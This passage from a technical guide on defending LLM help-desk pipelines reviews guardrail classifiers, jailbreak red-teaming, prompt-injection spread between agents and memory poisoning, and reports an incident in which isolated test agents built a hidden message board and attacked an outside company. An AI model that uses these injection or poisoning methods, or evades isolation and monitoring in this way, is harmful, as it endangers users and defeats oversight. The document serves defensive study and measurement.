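At the help desk, it is useful to give the guardrail the question along with the answer, because the question comes from someone the company trusts. An answer that tells the ticket agent to email an outside address may look ordinary by itself but odd as a reply to a question about a printer fault.

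A guardrail's approval means only that it found no violation of the policy it applies. The guardrail prompt from She and colleagues lists sixteen categories of unsafe content, including fraud, malware and privacy violations. An instruction to email a customer's details would belong in one of these categories only if the address were wrong, which the guardrail may have no way to check.

### Judging an answer beside its question

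Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared classifiers that judge a model's answer alone with classifiers that judge it alongside the question. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give information it should withhold. In these tests, the attacker is the user, and the forbidden subject is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

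Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for the input and another that read only the output. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the two classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The classifiers also raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

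A guardrail that reads only the output has much less text to process. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, Sharma and colleagues found an average of 19,323 tokens in the input and 607 in the output, so the output classifier had to read only about 3 per cent of the text. But some answers look harmless without their question. If a user and a model have settled on innocent words for dangerous things, the answer contains only the innocent words.

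Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then judges the response in that context while the model is still writing. The researchers paid people to attack this system and several others, and counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The table sets the older system's computing overhead at 100.

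| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
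| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older pair, and it also refused less ordinary traffic. But the difference in vulnerabilities could be due to chance, because there were only fifteen across both systems. If the systems were equally vulnerable and attackers found each vulnerability independently, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the fifteen about a quarter of the time. Together, the exchange classifier and the two later systems, which also judge answers alongside their questions, had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between this combined rate and the older pair's, although the later systems used newer classifiers and the attackers faced some different questions.

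The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the older output classifier, so some of the improvement may come from its size rather than its input. Its size also accounts for the 50 per cent increase in compute. The two systems protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

The later systems need much less computation because most exchanges never reach the larger classifier. In the two-stage system, a small classifier checks everything and passes about 10 per cent of traffic to a larger one. The newest system starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its answer. The probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation required.

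None of these systems is immune. Attackers in the paid programme found no jailbreak that got near-complete answers to every question from the two-stage system. However, experts working outside the programme did find jailbreaks that worked across questions, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The pipeline also has to act on a correct verdict in time. During the 2025 tests, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Tests of individual filters can therefore overstate the protection of the whole pipeline. The help desk can avoid this problem by holding back the whole answer until the guardrail has finished, since the ticket agent doesn't need to receive it word by word.

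Anthropic's results are weak evidence of how often a guardrail would catch a customer's hidden instruction, because the attackers and the forbidden content were very different. The results do support giving the help desk's guardrail the employee's question, which is useful information and contains none of the customer's text.

### Adding harmless documents

Tests by She and colleagues, published in October 2025, cover the next step, in which the system adds retrieved documents to the question. They used five guardrail models. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify unsafe content, and two were OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-oss models, which the researchers prompted to do the same.

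The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven public benchmarks. For each question, they retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia with BM25, a search method that matches words instead of comparing vectors. Eight language models answered the questions with those passages in their contexts. After leaving out prompts that were too long, the researchers had 54,179 responses.

Each guardrail judged every case with and without the passages. Input guardrails judged the question. Output guardrails judged the response, which was identical both times. Since the passages were harmless, She and colleagues reasoned that they should not change the verdict. They called any change a flip and defined

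flip rate = cases in which the verdict changed / all cases

| Guardrail's task | Average flip rate | Range across the five models | Flips that turned a right verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the question | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Judge the response | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% of a hand-labelled sample |

These figures measure how unstable the verdicts are in ordinary use, since nobody wrote or chose a passage to mislead a guardrail. They don't show how often a customer who tried to get a bad answer approved would succeed.

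The 64 per cent comes from 150 flips, 30 for each guardrail, which the researchers labelled themselves because the responses had no existing labels. The figure ranged from 33 per cent for Llama Guard 3, where the passages corrected more of the sampled verdicts than they made wrong, to 80 per cent for Llama Guard 4. Thirty flips are too few to give a precise figure for any one model.

She and colleagues interpret the bad flips as harmful content that the guardrails had previously caught and now missed, but at least 20 of them must have been false alarms. Including a further 50 flips on harmless questions, they labelled 200 in total. Of these, 127 turned a right verdict wrong, but only 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe".

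### Why a flip rate is not an error rate

Suppose an input guardrail judges 1,000 harmful questions and gets 900 right (an invented figure) without any documents. Based on She and colleagues' averages, adding documents would change 109 verdicts, about 78 from right to wrong and 31 from wrong to right.

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 822 | 78 | 900 |
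| Wrong without documents | 31 | 69 | 100 |
| Total | 853 | 147 | 1,000 |

The flip rate is 10.9 per cent, but the error rate rises only from 10 to 14.7 per cent, because the 31 corrections offset some of the 78 new errors. If the flips had split evenly between corrections and new errors, the error rate would not have changed.

A low flip rate doesn't mean a guardrail is accurate either. A guardrail that approved every question would have a flip rate of zero and would miss all 1,000. But a defender can calculate the flip rate without knowing any of the right answers. The help desk could run a month of real answers through its guardrail with and without the retrieved passages, then have someone read only the cases where the verdict changed.

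### What affects the flip rate

One passage produced most of the effect. With GPT-oss-20B as the output guardrail, the flip rate was 12.4 per cent with one passage and peaked at 15.5 per cent with eight. The other output guardrails' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points as the number of passages grew. Cutting the number of passages from five to one would therefore do little to reduce the flip rate.

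Irrelevant passages also flipped the guardrails' judgments. When She et al. gave the output guardrails random Wikipedia passages instead of relevant ones, the flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the five, so most of the flips remained. Retrieving passages with Contriever instead of BM25 lowered most flip rates but did not eliminate the flips.

A guardrail can be steady when judging questions but unsteady when judging responses, or the reverse. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on questions, at 24 per cent, but the lowest of the three Llama Guards on responses. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest of the five guardrails on questions and the least steady on responses. Flip rates also varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2 and 4 had their lowest flip rates on responses from Gemma-7B, while GPT-oss-20B had its highest. A team that replaces its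 language model should therefore test its guardrail again.

She and colleagues also tried 1,569 harmless questions from benchmarks that test whether models refuse too much. Input guardrails flipped about 14 per cent of their verdicts, but only a third of these flips turned a right verdict wrong. Together with the results for harmful questions, this suggests that harmless encyclopaedia text pushes input guardrails towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms but lets more harmful questions through. The evidence for output guardrails is less clear. Of the 50 hand-labelled flips on responses to harmless questions, 62 per cent made the verdict wrong.

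Much longer contexts may cause additional problems. *LongGuard* (2026) studies how guardrails trained on short text perform on text of up to 32,000 tokens. One set of tests surrounds an unsafe passage with increasing amounts of harmless text, and another repeats the unsafe passage as the text grows. Comparing the two separates the effect of length from the effect of dilution. A help desk whose guardrail reads long attachments should run a similar comparison at the lengths it handles.

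### Two attempts at a remedy

She and her colleagues tried two general remedies, and neither helped much. In the first, the GPT-oss models reasoned for longer before giving a verdict. The larger model's flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on responses. The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases, so the researchers left it out of the results.

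The second remedy was a prompt that told the guardrail to ignore retrieved passages. It lowered the flip rate for all five output guardrails and three of the five input guardrails. But for four of the input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse. The guardrail also still has to recognise which parts of its context are retrieved passages.

The simplest alternative is to withhold the passages from the guardrail that judges harm. The help desk could use one classifier to judge the question and answer for harmful content and another to check whether the passages support the answer. The answer would go forward only if both approved it. Only the support check would then read the customer's exact words, and its verdict should depend on the passages. It would still accept an answer that repeats a falsehood planted in the passages. She and colleagues did not test this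 arrangement.

The case for this design also rests on two comparisons. Anthropic compared judging responses alone with judging them together with their questions, and She and colleagues compared judging questions and responses with and without the passages. Neither study compared all three combinations of inputs on the same system. When harm depends on a simple fact, such as whether an email address belongs to the customer, a fixed rule enforced outside the model avoids the problem, as a later section explains.

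### When the guardrail and the generator share a base model

Building the guardrail from the same base model as the language model it checks is convenient, but both then start with the same weights and therefore the same gaps, such as a language that was rare in the training data or a phrasing that the base model tends to misinterpret. If a planted instruction succeeds because the language model misinterprets a phrase, the guardrail may misinterpret it too. The guardrail would then fail most often on the bad answers it is most needed to catch. The section on measurement covers the arithmetic for filters that tend to fail together.

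A guardrail can still work when it shares a base model with the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their first classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to protect the same model. They then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts. About 14 per cent succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2 per cent with the input classifier added, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers, a total reduction of about 96 per cent. The classifiers' different task and training may explain this, but so may their extreme caution, since this early system refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

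Guardrails with different base models can also make similar mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how three classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts. Two were separate language models of different sizes, fine-tuned from different base models, and the third was a probe that read the protected model's internal activity. The two separate models' rankings were more alike than those of the probe and the larger model, even though all three classifiers were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the larger model stopped more attacks than combining the two separate models.

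This suggests that a second guardrail adds more protection if it works from a different kind of information, and that changing the base model may not be enough. But the comparison was between guardrails, so it doesn't show how often a guardrail makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. The help desk could measure that by collecting answers in which its language model followed a planted instruction and counting how many the guardrail approved. The approval rate for ordinary bad answers could be much lower.

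### Models that grade other models

A grader is a language model that scores another model's output. Teams use the scores to choose between answers, test a new version of a system or select training data. Like an output guardrail, a grader reads a question and an answer, often with a rubric of what a good answer should contain. Anyone who can influence the answer can so influence the score and whatever depends on it. If the help desk used a grader to choose old tickets for retraining its reranker, a customer whose ticket scored well would contribute to the training data.

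Prize money in Anthropic's 2025 tests depended on a language model that graded each answer against a rubric. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak if it earned at least half the score of an unrestricted model's answer. Sharma and colleagues found that participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Very long answers, for example, earned points through their length. Many high-scoring answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggested.

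Grading errors of this kind make a defence look weaker than it is, but the opposite errors would hide real failures. Cunningham and colleagues' vulnerability counts also depend on similar grading. Some rows of their results contain only one or two vulnerabilities, so a single misgraded attack could change the comparison. People should read the successful attacks, and a sample of the failed ones, before anyone relies on such a count.

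Defenders can test a grader's stability the same way they test a guardrail's. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures how often a grader's safety verdict changes when researchers add a short explanation of terms it probably can't interpret, such as regional words or ones that appeared after its training. The calculation is the same as for She and colleagues' flip rate, and again the added text doesn't change which verdict is correct. But a flip may be an improvement here, because the explanation gives the grader information it needed. A grader would also score zero if the explanation never affected its verdicts, so the defender still has to check which verdicts were right.

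## Messages from one agent to another

Once the guardrail approves the help desk's answer, the software passes it to the ticket agent. The agent's next action depends on whether it treats the message as a task or as information, and its context usually contains little about who first wrote the words.

### The label a message receives

Chat models receive their context as a series of messages, each with a role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four roles: system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool. None is for another agent, so developers have to put another agent's message under one of these four. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), for instance, the other agents' answers go into the user message, each labeled with its agent's number.

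The choice matters because the roles carry different authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks them from highest to lowest as system, user, conversation history and tool. Suppose the help desk's language model receives the customer's attachment as a tool result, which ranks lowest, and quotes it in its answer. If the software then passes that answer to the ticket agent as a user message, the customer's words now rank second, even though no one decided to trust the customer more.

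Labelling every message from another agent as a tool result would prevent that rise, but an agent that exists to carry out other agents' requests can't ignore all instructions in those messages. By contrast, the developer of a RAG system can tell the model never to follow instructions in its documents, because the system needs only facts from them.

Developers also need to know how closely their own model follows the ranking. They could borrow the design of *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), which places competing options in user, tool and memory messages and varies the order between trials. This helps separate the effect of a message's role from that of its position.

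### How a summary loses the source

Some systems tell the receiver who sent a message. The message format in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) has one field for the sender and one for the content, but it doesn't show where the sender got the content.

Agents often pass on summaries instead of full text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sharing the full history of conversations under ten turns and summaries of medium-length ones. A summary can easily drop a phrase such as "according to the attachment" because the phrase seems irrelevant to the task.

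Suppose the help desk replaces its ticket agent with three agents: a reader that summarises tickets, a checker that compares the summary with company policy, and a sender that writes emails. A customer's attachment describes a printer fault and contains a request for the company to send the site's access log to an outside address, supposedly a repair firm's.

| Agent | What it receives | What it passes on |
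|---|---|---|
| Reader | The attachment, with the customer's request | "Fuser fault. Next step: send the access log to the repair firm", with the address |
| Checker | The summary, and a policy that allows the company to send logs to repair firms | The summary, marked as approved |
| Sender | The approved summary | An email containing the log |

The reader's summary is accurate except that it presents a customer's request as the company's next step. The checker applies the policy correctly, but it receives nothing that shows whether the address belongs to a repair firm. By the time the summary reaches the sender, two of the company's own agents have endorsed the instruction, and nothing shows the sender that it came from a customer.

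If the checker also received the attachment, it could identify who supplied the address, but it would then read the customer's exact words. The guardrail has the same trade-off. A list of approved repair firms that customers can't edit would help more than sending the attachment.

### The confused deputy

In the confused-deputy flaw mentioned earlier, a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file because it records each user's activity there. It also lets users choose the file where it saves their results. If a user who has no access to the billing file chooses it as the results file, the compiler overwrites it. The operating system allows this because it checks only whether the compiler has permission to write to the file.

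The sender at the help desk is in the same position. The mail server checks whether the sender is allowed to send emails, but not whether the customer is allowed to have the access log sent to a stranger.

A programmer could fix the compiler by making it check the user's own permissions before it opens the file. That works because the compiler can identify which user made the request. Here, the reader's summary left out that the request came from a customer, so the sender can't check that customer's permissions.

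### Requests from a peer agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are more willing to carry out a harmful request when it comes from another agent. In July 2025 they gave 18 models access to a command line and tried to make them install malware. The set included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, as well as several open models. The request came directly from the user, in a poisoned RAG document, or from a second agent that had read such a document.

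The researchers wrote six versions of the request and tried each up to three times per model. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of these trials (up to 18 for each route) succeeded. The last column below, counted from their detailed results, shows how often a given version worked on a given model.

| Route | Requests the system prompt told the agent to expect | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations of model and version |
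|---|---|---|---|
| User | User requests that can contain commands | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 74% |
| RAG document | User requests and documents that may contain commands | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 58% |
| Peer agent | Calls from other agents to complete specific operations | 18 of 18 (100%) | 81% |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. The clearest support comes from three models that resisted at least one of the other routes but not the peer agent. In contrast, a model based on DeepSeek-R1 ran all six versions when they came from the user but only four when they came from a peer.

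The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the route, because the system prompts also differed. According to the system prompt in the peer test, other agents would call on the receiving model to complete operations, so running a command from another agent was its assigned task.

The wording of the request also differed between the tests. In the user and document tests, the command came with pushy text, such as a demand to run it without asking for confirmation. In the peer test, the first agent passed on only the command, so the text most likely to raise suspicion never reached the receiving model. A fairer test would give the receiving model the same system prompt and wording each time and change only the apparent sender.

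These differences matter less to a defender than to the researchers' explanation. Real agents that run commands often have similar system prompts, and they also leave things out when they pass on a request. The results show that the whole arrangement was dangerous with models of that period, but not how much of the danger came from trust between agents.

### From self-spreading prompts to measured hops

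According to Lupinacci and colleagues, Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that a malicious prompt could make each agent pass a copy of it to the next. More powerful models carried out the attack more effectively, and labelling messages as written by a language model did not provide enough protection by itself. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers made images that spread in the same way, with the number of affected agents growing exponentially.

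In the later tests of AgentWorm and the Share-Borne AI Virus, the attacker's text tended to either arrive nearly intact or disappear. But when an attacker influences an agent's opinion, the next agent may adopt only part of that opinion.

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured this with chains of three agents that judged whether 32 Taiwanese politicians should lose their posts in the 2025 recall votes. Every agent received the same official evidence, and the first also read ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. Each agent passed its opinion and reasons to the next. Opinions ranged from −1 to +1 in seven steps.

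The first agent's opinion moved 0.171 towards recall, or about half a step, compared with matched chains in which no agent saw the comments. The second agent's moved 0.105 and the third's 0.078, so more than half of the effect had disappeared after two handoffs. When all three agents read the comments, the effect on the second and third was larger by 0.032 on average.

The agents partly corrected each other. When the opinion an agent received differed from the one it would have formed from the official evidence alone, it changed that opinion 42 per cent of the time. On average, it moved the opinion about a quarter of the way towards its own. Agents copied the previous opinion in 76 per cent of handoffs between copies of the same model, compared with 53 per cent when a different model had produced it.

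This correction depended on each agent having its own evidence. The sender at the help desk has no evidence about the repair firm's address, so there is no reason to expect the customer's influence to fade in the same way. Hsu and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who designs the comments to survive the handoffs.

Reading the agents' messages would have revealed little. Only 4.9 per cent of the first agents' explanations repeated a claim from the comments, and opinions shifted by 0.147 on average even when the explanation repeated none. The explanations did become more negative in tone. A monitor that searches messages for an attacker's claims would therefore miss most of this influence, though it might catch an instruction that has to be passed on word for word.

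### Lines, hubs and meshes

Many systems have more connections than a chain. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, compared five arrangements of five agents, all running the same model. The agents predicted a person's income, whether someone would reoffend, or whether a patient would return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with sexist ones, always yes for men and no for women, with a stereotype as the reason. They then counted how many later decisions changed. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, one of the models most affected.

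| Arrangement | Agents whose answers the researchers replaced | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Line | The first | About 25% of the second agent's |
| Line | The second | 32% of the third agent's |
| Hub | The central agent | About 27% of the outer agents' and 22% of its own |
| Hub | One to three outer agents | Almost none of the central agent's |
| Hub | All four outer agents | About 13.5% of the central agent's |
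| Every agent linked to all others | Four of five | 12% on average |
| Every agent linked to three others | Four of five | 10% on average |

In the two densely connected arrangements, replacing one to three agents' answers had less effect than replacing four. In a line, replacing an answer later in the line usually did more damage, because fewer agents remained to correct it. A defender should therefore look first at the central agent of a hub and the last few agents in a line.

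The way the agents reach a decision may be part of the explanation, along with the number of connections. In the dense arrangements, each agent made its own decision before seeing the others' answers, and a majority vote settled the result. In a line, every agent after the first saw the previous answer before making its only decision, and the last agent decided the result alone. Two designs with the same number of connections could therefore differ in how well they resist a bad answer.

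Results from the fifth arrangement, a ring, suggest that rewording can make a bad answer harder to resist. The first agent in the ring decides again at the end, after hearing from the fifth. When Chataigner and colleagues replaced the fifth agent's answer, so that the first received the sexist reason directly, about 14 per cent of the first agent's final decisions changed. When they replaced the fourth agent's answer instead, and the fifth passed on its own version, 28 per cent changed. They suggest that the first agent recognised open bias but not a paraphrase of it. This is one result for one model, but it would apply directly to the reader's summary at the help desk.

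Some models overreacted. When Gemma-4-26B-A4B agents were arranged in a line, 17 to 30 per cent of later decisions changed, on balance away from the sexist answer. An agent that reacts against a bad answer can also abandon a correct decision, so these changes weren't necessarily corrections. An auditor also couldn't rely on the stated reasons, because Qwen3-8B sometimes rejected reasoning based on gender and still reversed its decision in the biased direction.

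Attacks designed for a single agent can also stop at the first agent they reach. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested two such attacks, which succeeded in 37 to 77 per cent of attempts on single agents but never on three frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Part of this drop is probably because the goal was harder on the multi-agent systems, where success meant a harmful action such as deleting a file. On single agents, it meant a wrong output or a click on a malicious pop-up.

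Liang and colleagues adapted an attack to the arrangement of agents, and it succeeded in 40 to 78 per cent of attempts on the same frameworks. As with PoisonedRAG and the reranker, a defender who tested only the older attacks would have measured resistance that the design provided by accident. Keeping the arrangement secret gave little protection because the agents revealed it in their answers.

### A channel missing from the design

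All these experiments began with a known list of connections. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

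The agents shared an internal service for downloading software packages. METR found that the service did not keep its users' activity separate, so one agent could leave text there and another could find it. OpenAI's technical report, also from August, dates the first messages to May, when agents wrote them without breaking in, using credentials the company had issued for installing software.

On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to an improvised message board, but incident leaders did not yet understand its significance. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave notes in the service.

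A diagram of intended messages would have shown no connection between these agents. A table like the help desk's would have shown every agent writing to and reading from the same service, but only if it listed what agents could do there as well as what they were supposed to do. With 1,200 agents, that one service creates about 1.4 million possible pairs of sender and receiver. A defender may also have to treat agents, and not only outsiders, as possible contributors to a shared store.

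OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, and trains its models to work together through an official tool. It believes this training encouraged the agents to improvise channels where the tool was unavailable. The company is now isolating, restricting or replacing the services that risky runs can still reach. In other systems, agents could still exchange messages after a defender removes the official messaging tool if they share a writable cache, log or folder.

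### Authenticated senders, fixed formats and narrower authority

A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, can prove which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. This stops an outsider from posing as the help desk's reader. If each agent has its own key, signatures also help investigators tell agents apart, which is hard when agents share one credential.

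A valid signature does not prove that a message is free of an attacker's influence. In the three-agent example, the reader and the checker did send their messages, so both signatures would be valid and the log would still go to the stranger. A signature would also be valid in Lupinacci and colleagues' peer test, where the command came from a genuine agent that had read a poisoned document.

Fixed message formats limit what an agent can pass on. Hsu and colleagues reran their chains with different parts of the message removed. The figures below show how far the second and third agents' opinions were from those they would have formed from the official evidence alone.

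| What each agent passed on | Average shift towards recall |
|---|---|
| Opinion, confidence and written reasons | 0.097 |
| Written reasons only | 0.067 |
| Opinion and confidence only | 0.021 |

Removing the written reasons cut the shift by almost four-fifths. It may also have made the agents' judgements worse, because it removed good reasons along with bad ones, but Hsu and colleagues did not measure this.

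A message format helps only if its fields can't carry what the attacker needs. At the help desk, the reader could choose a fault code and an action from fixed lists. But if the format also had an email address field, the customer's address would pass through unchanged, and a notes field could carry the whole instruction.

Narrowing the receiving model's authority works even when the message is malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their tests on three of the models with a tool meant only to check whether a network address responds. The user and document attacks still worked, because the models passed the attacker's command to the tool along with the address. The peer attack failed on all three, because the receiving model passed only the address. With a file-search tool that could also start other programs, the peer attack worked again on all three.

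In the first of these tests, the result depended on what the model passed to the tool, and another model might pass something different. A tool that accepts only a valid address would block the command every time. Similarly, the help desk's sender could have a mail tool that delivers only to the customer's registered address and to approved repair firms. The stranger would then receive nothing, even if the reader and the checker had both endorsed the request.

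Liang and colleagues instead tried to limit how far agents trust one another. In preliminary experiments, their prototype blocked 94.8 per cent of the spread between agents. An attack designed with that defence in mind might get past it more often, so the prototype offers weaker protection than a mail tool that can't send to the stranger's address.

Even with a fixed list of recipients, one customer could ask for another customer's log to be sent to an approved repair firm, and the mail tool would allow it. To prevent this, the sender would have to act with the permissions of whoever started the request, as the repaired compiler does. This works only if the customer's identity stays attached to the request through every summary, which is the purpose of SafeFlow and the other labelling systems in a later section.

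## Model outputs that are stored and retrieved later

The help desk's assistant can retrieve the ticket agent's summaries months later, so a customer's influence can continue after their ticket has closed. Many agents have a similar loop, usually called long-term memory, in which they save facts, summaries or records of past tasks and later retrieve the ones most similar to a new task.

### One ticket summary in two sessions

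Suppose in March a customer reports a fuser fault and claims in an attachment that the manufacturer now receives error logs at a new address, which is really the customer's own. The ticket agent closes the ticket with a summary of the fault and a note that logs go to the manufacturer at that address. In June, another customer reports the same fault, and an employee asks the assistant where to send the log.

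| Session | Asset | First customer's capability | Apparent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Attachment | Make arbitrary changes | The customer |
| March | Ticket agent's context | Influence | The company's language model |
| March | Summary, before storage | Influence | The ticket agent |
| March to June | Summary, in the store | Influence | The ticket agent |
| June | Language model's context | Influence, or contribute if the summary quotes the attachment | The ticket agent |
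| June | Answer about the second customer's log | Influence | The company's language model |

Storing the summary does not change the rating on the nine-part scale, because the customer influences the summary both before and after it is stored. But the influence now lasts until someone deletes the summary, can reach any employee who asks about that fault, and appears under the ticket agent's name. A defender should record these three effects next to the rating.

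The attachment is also in the store and could mislead the assistant in June on its own. But the store lists it as a customer's file, so a rule or an employee can discount it. Deleting the attachment would not delete the summary.

When the June ticket closes, the agent may write a second summary with the same address. The store would then hold two matching company records, both based on one customer's claim. A defence that takes a vote among passages, such as RobustRAG, would count them as two votes. Limiting each customer to one vote wouldn't help, because both records appear to come from the ticket agent.

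### How summarising hides the source

Stored summaries can lose the record of their source, as the reader agent's summary did in the three-agent example. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this "provenance loss".

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often language models misrepresent the source of text they store as memories. They asked models to turn outside text into useful memories, without asking them to keep track of sources. In scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, 96 to 100 per cent of the memories presented the outside text as the user's own history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. These memories didn't always lead to a harmful action. With one small model, 99 per cent of memories misrepresented their source but only 8 per cent of attacks succeeded,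 so a low attack success rate doesn't show that stored memories identify their sources correctly.

Summarising can also remove doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote every remark as a confident fact, while a store that kept the original wording never did. In a separate test, agents deciding access requests wrongly granted 81 per cent of them when the record stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, but 0 to 40 per cent when it said "probably". Naming a source in the record usually made no difference.

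Kwon's tests were small and artificial, but they show that this failure doesn't require an attacker. In one test, Alice really had been an administrator, but the company had revoked her access in a session that the memory product never received. The agent still granted about 70 per cent of the requests.

Turning off long-term memory doesn't remove the problem entirely. In long sessions, many agents summarise earlier context to free up space, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes how this also discards sources.

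### Experiments on poisoned memory

AgentPoison, an early attack from 2024, required direct access to the agent's memory, but later experiments tested attackers with less access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants records in a shared memory by asking the agent questions. One goal was to make a medical agent fetch the wrong patient's data. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated that test with and without genuine entries in the memory.

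In two other experiments, the attacker had no access to the agent. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), the attacker could only send emails and calendar invitations to the agent's user. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted text in outside material, such as web pages and documents, that two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, read while working.

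| Experiment | Genuine entries in the memory | Planted successfully | Changed later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | None or four at first, then 30 to 50 on other subjects | 98% | 77% of test questions |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | None | 100% | 62% |
| The same | Six, two of them about the same patient | 27% | 7% |
| Torres and colleagues | A simulated working week | 98% | About 60% |
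| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | None described in the test cases | 34% | 17% of those planted |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | None described in the test cases | 67% | 65% of those planted |

In MINJA's main test, the genuine entries were unlikely to be retrieved in place of the attacker's, because none mentioned the patient or product under attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of genuine queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69 to 31 per cent on one set of medical records. It stayed near 90 per cent on another and 98 per cent on a shopping task.

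In Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' test, just six genuine entries stopped nearly all the attacks, probably because two of them concerned the right patient. As with PoisonedRAG, the number of genuine entries on the same subject seems to matter more than the size of the store. But the test covered only one patient and one question, and its search compared spelling instead of meaning. Retrieving ten entries instead of three brought the attacks' success rate back up to 38 per cent.

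A week of genuine emails and meetings gave much less protection in the tests by Torres and colleagues, possibly because an attacker can present a false entry as an update, such as a colleague's new email address, which makes the correct entry look out of date. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents retrieved the planted entry in 57 to 100 per cent of trials. The paper doesn't specify whether the 60 per cent figure counts all trials or only those in which the agent retrieved the entry.

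For Dash and colleagues, the last column counts only attacks that had already reached the memory. The overall success rate is about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. Both agents ran the same model, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES saves material more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it. The help desk is closer to HERMES because it summarises every ticket and searches the store for every question.

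### When stored influence grows

Suppose the help desk's store holds 1,000 summaries, of which 20 are tainted, meaning that an attacker's text has influenced them. Each month the ticket agent adds 100 summaries, and the software deletes a random 10 per cent of the old ones. If 5 per cent of the new summaries always derive from tainted ones, then

tainted next month = 0.9 × tainted now + 5

The number of tainted summaries in storage rises from 20 to 23 in the first month and eventually levels off at 50, when five arrive and five expire each month. Without expiry, it would rise by five every month. Expiry therefore limits the number of tainted summaries but can't eliminate them while the share of new summaries that are tainted stays fixed.

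In practice that share would change, because a store with fewer tainted entries has fewer to pass on. Suppose instead that each tainted entry leads to r new ones per month, on average, and that a share e of all entries expires each month. Then

tainted next month = (1 + r − e) × tainted now

The taint grows if r is greater than e and dies out if r is smaller.

| New tainted entries per existing one (r) | Monthly expiry (e) | Tainted after a year, starting from 20 |
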